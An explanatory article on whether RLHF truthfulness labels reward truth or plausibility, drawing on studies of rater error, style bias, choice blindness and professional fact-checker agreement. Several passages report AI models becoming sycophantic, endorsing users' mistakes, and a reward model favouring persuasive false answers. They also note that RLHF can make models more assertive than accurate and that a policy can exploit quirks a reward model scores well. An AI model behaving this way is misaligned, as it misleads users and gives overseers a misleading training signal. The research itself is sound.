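# Can human feedback reward truth rather than plausibility? The evidence from fact-checking research

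## How human judgments become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will score highly. Some of these judgments are about truth, as when a rater marks a statement as accurate or inaccurate, or is asked to choose the more accurate of two answers. Such judgments are called truthfulness labels. Fact-checking research has examined how well people make them, so it is directly relevant to what a model can learn from these labels.

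Suppose a user asks who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. One answer is "Marie Curie." The other is "The first person to win two Nobel Prizes was the American chemist Linus Pauling, who received the chemistry prize in 1954 for his work on the chemical bond and the Peace Prize for 1962 for his campaign against nuclear testing." Curie had won her second prize by 1911, so the short answer is true and the long one is false, although nearly every detail in the long one is correct. A rater may pick the long answer because they believe it, or because they know it was Curie but think a bare name is a poor reply. The training data record the same preference for the long answer in either case.

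Real data have this ambiguity too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset, a public collection of ratings. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One system replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second reply. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the choice agrees with the facts, but a preference for full sentences and polite caveats would explain it equally well. Only pairs like Curie and Pauling, where the more polished reply is false, could show whether the rater was rewarding truth or polish.

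### From a choice to a number

The standard procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. This model is called the policy, and it is the model that training will change. It produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater says which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The two answers and the choice form a preference pair. The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of a language model whose final layer is changed to output a single number for each answer. Finally, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

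Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the procedure its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, typically spending three to five seconds on each pair. They could also call the clips equally good. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. Such quick judgments were reasonable because a person can see whether a simulated robot lands a backflip, whereas nobody can tell from the sentence about Pauling whether someone else was first.

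To turn choices into scores, RLHF borrows a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model to fit its predicted probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70 of 100 raters choose the Pauling answer, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85,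 in favour of that answer.

Only the differences between rewards affect a reward model's predictions, so adding 10 to every reward would leave them all unchanged. A score of 3 means that the model predicts raters will prefer the answer to one with a score of 2, not that the answer is good, let alone true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore concludes that a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measuring device. The score reflects whatever aspects of the answer the raters actually judged.

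### What the formula assumes about raters

Giving each answer a single score assumes that preferences never run in a circle. Suppose raters prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No three scores can reproduce that pattern, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to model preferences directly. The formula also assumes that all raters share the same hidden rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the result.

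The assumption about raters' mistakes matters most for truth. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater perceives each answer's reward plus random noise, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies as following a Gumbel distribution. Wrong choices are therefore random errors that become rarer as the gap between the answers' rewards grows. Christiano and colleagues, however, added an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people keep making some errors however obvious the difference is.

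That correction accounts for slips of attention, but not for errors that most raters share. If 70 of 100 raters choose the Pauling answer because it sounds informed, the model cannot identify those choices as mistakes, and it assigns that answer the higher reward. Some researchers give each rater a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the reward difference. A high β means that the rater's choices closely follow the hidden rewards, so the parameter helps to discount careless raters. But the model estimates the hidden rewards from the same choices, so if most raters judge by fluency, the rater with the highest β may be the one who does so most consistently.

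Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found signs that inconsistent ratings skew results as well as adding noise. Removing the least consistent raters from the data they studied flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out. These were judgments of harm, where people may legitimately differ, so the figures do not carry over to factual questions. They are still evidence against relying on averaging alone to correct for bad labels.

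### From the number to the model

The policy update does not simply chase the highest score. Left to do so, the policy could drift far from its starting point and find oddities that the reward model happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Liu and colleagues give the solution that balances the two:

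new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give either Nobel answer and the reward difference is 0.85, as above, the ideal solution favours Pauling by about 5 to 1 with τ at 0.5 and by nearly 5,000 to 1 with τ at 0.1. In the second case, a 70–30 split among raters becomes near-certainty in the model, so training can amplify a small error in the labels. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula and its assumptions.

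### Where truth can enter

The simplest method rewards truth only as part of the rater's overall preference between answers. Developers commonly tell raters to look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes honesty here as accurate information with a suitable expression of uncertainty. Some researchers treat honesty as part of helpfulness. The rater weighs accuracy against everything else but records only one choice, so nobody can tell from it how much accuracy counted or whether the rater checked it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists preferring a fluent but wrong answer among the common errors in preference data.

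A developer can instead ask raters to judge accuracy separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web, and chose among "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution", or said that they could not confidently assess the sentence. They judged about 25 sentences an hour, taking some thirty times as long over each one as Christiano's contractors took over a pair of clips. The researchers chose sentences over whole answers because it was easier to collect good gold labels for sentences. Gold labels are the verdicts treated as correct when raters are scored.

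Even one sentence can mix true and false claims. The Pauling sentence makes at least four claims: that he was an American chemist, that he won the chemistry prize in 1954 for work on the chemical bond, that he won the Peace Prize for 1962 for opposing nuclear tests, and that he was the first person with two prizes. Only the last is false. Checking each claim separately would show exactly which one is wrong. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence on each, and rates the claims before it rates the whole sentence.

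Annotators agree less often on finer checks, however. For *RAGTruth* (2024), an early collection of errors in AI-written text, paid annotators with relevant degrees had the model's source material and marked the exact stretches that were wrong. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and on 78.8% of the marked stretches. Claim-level verdicts must also be combined into one reward, and the rule for combining them can score an answer with a false claim above one without. Rewarding the share of claims that are true gives the Curie answer 1 and the Pauling answer 0.75, while rewarding the number of true claims gives them 1 and 3.

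The large developers have made public only part of what they collect today. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces a passage on the earlier Claude 4 models that also lists data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who have opted in. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest description of the rewards. OpenAI scores answers on several signals at once, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. At OpenAI, at least, correctness is therefore a separate signal. For one update, the company added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. ChatGPT also sometimes shows its users two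 answers and asks which they prefer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, mentions user interactions and material created by experienced professionals. Neither company explains in these documents who or what decides that an answer is correct, how long a human rater gets, or how often two raters agree.

### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated, such as how often raters reach the same verdict. Validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. If a hundred raters all prefer the Pauling answer, their label is reliable but not a valid measure of truth. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent answers for years about a quality the developer didn't mean to measure. A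 rater who reads "accurate" as "sounds right to me" would be just as consistent, but would be judging plausibility.

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two people will often agree by luck, above all when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

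κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two checkers, A and B, each judge the same 100 claims.

| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| A: false | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A and B agree on 85 of the 100 claims, but much of that agreement could be chance, because A calls 87% of claims false and B calls 88% false. If each assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "false" on 0.87 × 0.88 = 76.56% of claims and "true" on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.12%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. If the claims had been evenly divided between true and false, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

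Whether 0.31 is a fair summary depends on what the labels are for. At least one checker called 20 of the claims true, and on only 5 of those did the other agree, so anyone who needed a list of true claims would be right to worry. Someone who wanted only to discard falsehoods might find the checkers serviceable. Two other statistics often appear in this literature:

- Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic as kappa but allows any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales; here it is 0.32.
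- Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that reacts much less to a lopsided mix of verdicts; here it is 0.81.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.81 on identical data is a good reason to publish more than one figure. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared an AI judge's factuality labels with a human expert's and found 91.1% agreement, with kappa and AC1 both at 0.82. Because the two coincide, a lopsided mix of labels cannot explain the high agreement. Agreement on preferences is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. Lodoen and Orchard cite 76% agreement among OpenAI's raters, who were selected partly for agreeing with one another, and 63% among Anthropic's. If raters choose between two answers shown in random order, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so those percentages correspond to kappas of roughly 0.5 and 0.26.

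Better instructions can raise agreement between annotators. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on reading a model's instructions from its internal activity (unrelated to the dataset of the same name), had people label unsupported statements. Kappa was 0.532 at first. After the researchers rewrote the guidelines to separate real additions from acceptable paraphrase, it reached 0.746 on a second set of items. The annotators had come to apply the same rule, but a rise in kappa cannot show that the rule was right. Testing that requires gold labels, which usually come from more careful human judgment. In this case, the same annotators produced them by talking through their disagreements.

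Fact-checking shows how good such careful judgment can get. Professional fact-checkers have time to find documents and question sources, while an RLHF rater may have only minutes or seconds. Researchers have measured how often these professionals agree with one another. If they agree closely, ordinary truthfulness labels are probably weak because raters lack time, tools or training, which a developer could provide. If they disagree about the same claims, more time and money for raters will not be enough, because some of the problem must come from the claims themselves or the rating scales.

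## What raters reward when they do not check the facts

Raters tend to use style as a substitute for accuracy because they can see it without research. A rater comparing two answers to the question "Who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes?" can see at once that the one naming Linus Pauling is longer, more detailed and more confident than the one that says only "Marie Curie". The rater has to leave the page, search and read to find out whether Pauling is correct. That takes time, so a rater paid a fixed sum per task loses money by checking.

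This shortcut often works. Suppose the better-written answer is also the more accurate one in 80% of pairs (an invented figure). A rater who always picks the better-written answer will be right 80% of the time without checking anything, and a developer who compares the labels with the facts may be satisfied. But this rater and everyone else who uses the same shortcut will be wrong on the same 20% of pairs.

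### How much factual errors count

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this idea in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, some written by people and some by four language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, repetition, unjustified refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction, and posing as a person or offering to do things a chatbot cannot do. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important.

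The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. They used Lasso regression, a method that predicts one quantity from several others and sets the weights of the least useful ones to zero. Six of the ten kinds of error had an effect, and the other four were very rare. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

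That low weight may mean that raters did not mind factual errors, or that they did not notice them. The regression cannot separate the two explanations, because crowdworkers also marked the factual errors. If these workers missed many errors, many false texts would have counted as accurate, and the measured penalty would have shrunk however much raters cared about truth.

The pay suggests that the workers did not spend long on each pair of texts. They received £0.30 for scoring a pair and £0.60 for marking the errors in one, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair and less than three minutes searching both texts for errors. By comparison, the raters whom Jain and colleagues employed at Google DeepMind spent nearly two and a half minutes on a single sentence.

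Hosking and colleagues also included some texts that the same model had written for a different request, mainly to check that workers were paying attention. The workers passed, giving the misplaced text the lower score over 97% of the time. Such a text should lose marks for relevance but not for truth, and the instructions told workers to judge the facts regardless of the request. Yet they also rated the misplaced texts as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that people quickly form a general opinion of a text and let it influence their other judgments. If so, ratings of accuracy may still reflect overall quality, even when developers ask about accuracy separately.

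Asking workers to mark errors seemed to change what they rewarded. Those workers also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the other group's scores did. Part of this difference may come from workers keeping their scores consistent with their own error marks.

### Confident answers

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models how to write. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked 1,500 of the resulting texts without seeing the instructions. The researchers then carefully checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

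| Hidden instruction | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Texts with a factual error, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. A developer who used the crowdworkers' marks as a reward for accuracy would have favoured the style with the most errors. The workers were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, so telling raters to check is evidently not enough to make them do it.

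The comparison has weaknesses. The authors had a hypothesis about the result and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Their 300 texts covered five conditions, so each percentage rests on about 60 texts or fewer. The 24.6% figure fits 14 errors in 57 texts, and 12.5% fits 6 in 48. These samples are too small to show that assertive texts contained more errors than cautious ones. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But chance can hardly explain why the authors found errors in about a quarter of the assertive texts while the crowdworkers found them in one out of 45.

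Complex language, unlike a confident tone, did not widen the gap between the errors crowdworkers found and those the authors found. The workers missed most factual errors in both simple and complex texts. They found errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the authors found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

Texts that sounded more assertive also tended to receive higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). This alone does not prove bias, because good answers may simply sound more confident. But Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality, though only preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways.

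### Agreement with the user

Raters can also quickly see whether an answer agrees with the person who asked. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. To see whether people reward it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same.

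Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. GPT-4 judged the truthfulness, so that feature may partly reflect how plausible an answer sounds.

A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a user state one of them, then compared a reply that convincingly agreed with a reply that corrected the mistake and explained it. They could not use the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which the researchers defined as those that the AI model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The false replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The workers were judging replies to someone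 else's misconception, so vanity cannot explain their mistakes, and some of them could not tell which reply was right.

The researchers also tested the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When the true reply only stated the correction, the model scored the false reply higher 95% of the time. When the true reply included an explanation, it usually scored higher, although the false reply still did better on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. An explanation does not make a correction truer, so the reward model must have been scoring something besides truth, which puts a bare correction at the same disadvantage as the bare answer "Marie Curie".

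Later work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. At Meta, they used an AI grader to judge how valid users' claims were and how far each answer agreed with them. They applied it to hh-rlhf and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous pairs of answers, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

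| Pairs | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement more when the user's factual claim was valid than when it was contested, as they would if they had some sense of what was true. The results for invalid moral claims, in the bottom row, are less reassuring. Voters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured answers that agreed with such claims, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how the data were collected matters, since someone voting for a favourite chatbot may judge differently from an annotator thinking about values.

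### Formatting and citations in recent votes

Style still predicts how people vote on current models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous answers. The 116 models included GPT-5.3 and other recent systems. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other features of its style, the researchers found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with a more varied vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, these effects would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%, respectively.

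Each effect is small, but adjusting for style as a whole moved 36 of the models by at least ten places in the ranking. The site's operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. Part of the effect may reflect quality rather than bias, because a clearly laid-out answer may also be a better one. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that their adjusted ranking matched independent tests of ability any better than the raw ranking did.

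Citations are more informative here, because raters can count them without opening them to check whether they support the text. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had an AI system check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In their Bradley–Terry model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as strong a preference as supporting ones. This is a correlation, and voters may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

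Voters also favoured longer answers, but the effect was less than half as large for simple factual questions, perhaps because people who want a date or a name do not want to read three paragraphs. This weaker preference for length does not show that voters preferred correct answers.

### Errors that raters can see

Raters do penalise some errors when the evidence is in front of them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied how 31 PhD-level annotators judged 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Some answers had mismatched citations, such as a number in the text with no matching entry in the reference list, which a reader can spot without opening any sources. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches than its rival was 10.1 percentage points less likely to win. An answer one standard deviation longer than its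 rival was 21.4 points more likely to win, so length may have swayed even these annotators more than a visible fault did. The sample is small, and the results are again correlations.

Raters who know the subject can notice less obvious faults. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025), a site for comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claims beside them. The public voters in Search Arena showed almost no such preference. A specialist may recognise a paper from its authors and year and know within seconds roughly what it found, while anyone else would have to find the paper and read it.

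### Whether there was a preference to record

A rater who neither knows the answer nor looks it up still has to give a judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues compare this to a well-known problem in opinion surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because someone asked. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

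Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM ratings dataset for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. In one, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and the same annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning ratings with no real opinion behind them. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, based on whatever came to mind first. One annotator gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings, and the researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

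A small test with recent models fits that view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The answers differed mainly in how they used personal information, so the test measured taste more than factual judgment.

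*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choices. The method came from earlier experiments on choice blindness, in which people chose between photographs of faces and often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the wrong one. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and then explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, leaving 91% unnoticed.

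One pair of answers was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Someone who had checked the facts would probably not have written that.

The 91% figure does not mean that people had no preferences. In about a third of all swaps, participants raised no objection, yet their explanation described the answer they had originally chosen. They may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. The swaps also came after the choice, so they test how well people remember and monitor their decisions more than whether those decisions were sound. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance, which is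 a more direct sign of unreliable labels.

Wu then measured how much unreliable labels would harm a reward model. He trained two small reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in hh-rlhf, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. He tracked the reward margin, the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. The margin halved when he had swapped 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Yet reward models are usually tested by how often they give the preferred answer the higher score, and that rate barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

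The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If a share p of raters prefer an answer and a random share s of the labels are swapped, the recorded preference becomes:

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

In the earlier example, 70% of raters choose Pauling, which gives that answer a lead of 0.85 in reward. Swapping 24% of the labels at random reduces the recorded preference to about 60% and halves the lead to 0.42. Pauling is still ahead, though, and the usual test measures only which answer is ahead. Random errors shrink the lead but do not change the order until half the labels are swapped.

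When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, he almost destroyed the signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is a concern because people's choices also seem least stable on close calls. When he swapped half of all labels at random, they carried no information about quality, and the smaller model tended to rank longer answers higher. These experiments do not show how many labels are wrong in practice. Both models were also much smaller than the reward models developers use, and the larger of the two tolerated about twice as many swaps.

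### What an unchecked preference measures

A simple model helps to make sense of such labels. Suppose a rater can tell which answer is more accurate in a share k of pairs, because they know the subject or can see the error. In the remaining pairs they choose whichever answer seems more plausible, and that turns out to be the true one in a share s of cases. Then:

Chance of preferring the true answer = k + (1 − k)s

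If two answers are equally plausible, s is 0.5. That should be roughly true in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which planted errors in one of two similar answers. Annotators who did not call a tie picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time. In this model, that means they recognised the better answer in about 54% of pairs and guessed in the rest. The same annotators would have been right only 54% of the time if the false answer had always been more plausible, and every time if the true answer had always been more plausible.

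The annotators know the same amount in each case. When raters do not check the facts, their preferences therefore measure plausibility, except where they happen to know better. How often those preferences favour the truth depends on the answers as well as on the rater. A developer who finds that raters are 77% accurate on one model's answers cannot assume the same for the next model, whose mistakes may be better written.

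## How far professional fact-checkers agree

*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) summarises the usual steps of a professional fact-check, which the journalism scholar Lucas Graves observed at three American organisations. The checker traces a claim to its source, often asks the speaker to explain it, consults official data and experts, and publishes the evidence with the verdict. The rate at which two organisations agree when they separately check the same claims is a rough guide to how good a truthfulness label can be when raters do check.

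Disagreement between fact-checkers limits how accurate they can be on average. If a claim has one correct verdict and two checkers give different ones, at most one of them is right. So if they disagree on a share d of claims, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2. Checkers who disagree on 30% of claims, for example, are right on average at most 85% of the time. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both checkers can give the same wrong verdict.

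Estimates of professional agreement run from under two-thirds to 100%. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted as agreement.

### Agreement that a claim is false

The communication researcher Michelle Amazeen reported the highest rates of agreement. She compared how FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column judged claims in advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* tabulates the results. The organisations agreed on 95% to 100% of claims, depending on the year and which of them had checked the claim. That comes to about three disagreements in 150 claims. Some of the percentages are based on very few claims, and the 100% for PolitiFact and the Fact Checker in 2008 covers only two.

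Amazeen's test was also easy to pass. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", while the Fact Checker gave false statements one to four Pinocchios. Amazeen told the journalism institute Poynter (2017) that the two scales had corresponded little in her earlier work, and that one Pinocchio did not consistently mean "Mostly True". She therefore treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. Two organisations could count as agreeing even if one had found a modest exaggeration and the other a complete invention.

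Journalists working quickly also tend to agree. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) reports a count by the Duke Reporters' Lab, a university centre that tracks fact-checking. Its student researchers logged the verdicts of seven news organisations during and just after a debate between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The organisations checked 81 claims in total. Of these, 24 were checked by more than one organisation, and the verdicts conflicted on three.

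Fact-checkers can disagree about a statement without disputing any fact. Trump had said that Bill Clinton was impeached, lost his law licence and paid an $850,000 fine to Paula Jones. Politico called Trump wrong because the payment was a settlement, not a fine. *The New York Times* rated the statement "mostly accurate" because Clinton had been impeached and had lost his licence for a time. Each organisation mentioned the facts that the other stressed. More research would not have resolved the disagreement, because they differed over which part of the statement mattered.

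### Agreement on how false it is

The political scientist Chloe Lim used a harder test, comparing the ratings that PolitiFact and the Fact Checker gave to statements by candidates in the 2016 election. Her study exists in two versions, and people often attribute figures from one to the other. The well-known kappa of 0.52 comes from the 2017 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*. Lim wrote there that the two fact-checkers had "little agreement in their ratings". The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), is milder. It reports that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". Both organisations had checked only about one statement in ten.

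The published version covers 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Fact Checker, with 77 statements in common. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of these, or 64%. The encyclopedia article *Fact checking* adds that another 22 received close ratings, so agreement would be 92% if close ratings counted.

Kappa in its basic form treats all disagreements as equally serious, so a split between "Half True" and "Mostly False" lowers it as much as a split between "True" and "False". Lim's draft made this problem worse by also reporting that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines about fact-checkers being bad at their jobs. Poynter checked the draft's tables and found no case in which one organisation had called a statement true and the other had called it false, or even come within one step of doing so. Lim had divided each five-step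 scale in two and counted ratings on different sides of the divide as opposites, even if they were neighbours. At least seven of the 14 statements had received ratings only one step apart.

Still, anyone comparing or combining the two scales has to decide which ratings match, and the people who use the scales do not agree on that. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter that one Pinocchio could mean either "Mostly True" or "Half True". Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Fact Checker, described the line between two and three Pinocchios as fuzzy. The *Post* abandoned the column after Kessler left in 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*), so there are no new examples that could settle the question.

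Marietta, Barker and Bowser reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015). They collected everything that PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Fact Checker had published on whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what effects the national debt will have. They asked whether a citizen would get the same picture from each site, and found substantial differences in both the questions the sites asked and the answers they gave. The sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined racism. Because the study compared topics, the sites were often judging different statements, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably two checkers would rate the same one. But the topic on which they agreed has a well-documented physical answer, while the consequences of the debt depend partly on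 forecasts and on what one counts as harm.

Studies that compare published ratings of the same claim without adjusting them find fairly similar rates of agreement. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites a Brazilian study of five organisations during the 2022 presidential election, which found the same verdict on 97 of 142 overlapping checks, or 68%. Lim found 64%, and the largest American comparison found 70%.

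### From 228 differences to one

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared ratings from PolitiFact and the rumour-checking site Snopes. They gathered over 22,000 articles that the two sites had published between 2016 and August 2022. A program matched claims by the words they shared and found 749 claims on Snopes with a counterpart on PolitiFact. After the researchers merged "Pants on Fire" with "False", 521 of these pairs (69.6%) had identical ratings.

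The researchers then read the 228 differing pairs and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating systems | 98 | Snopes has extra ratings, such as "Miscaptioned", "Scam" and "Satire" |
| Focus | 59 | Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise: "False" on Snopes, but "Mostly False" on PolitiFact, because budgets for members' offices had grown |
| Different claims | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot ("True"); only one person died that day ("False") |
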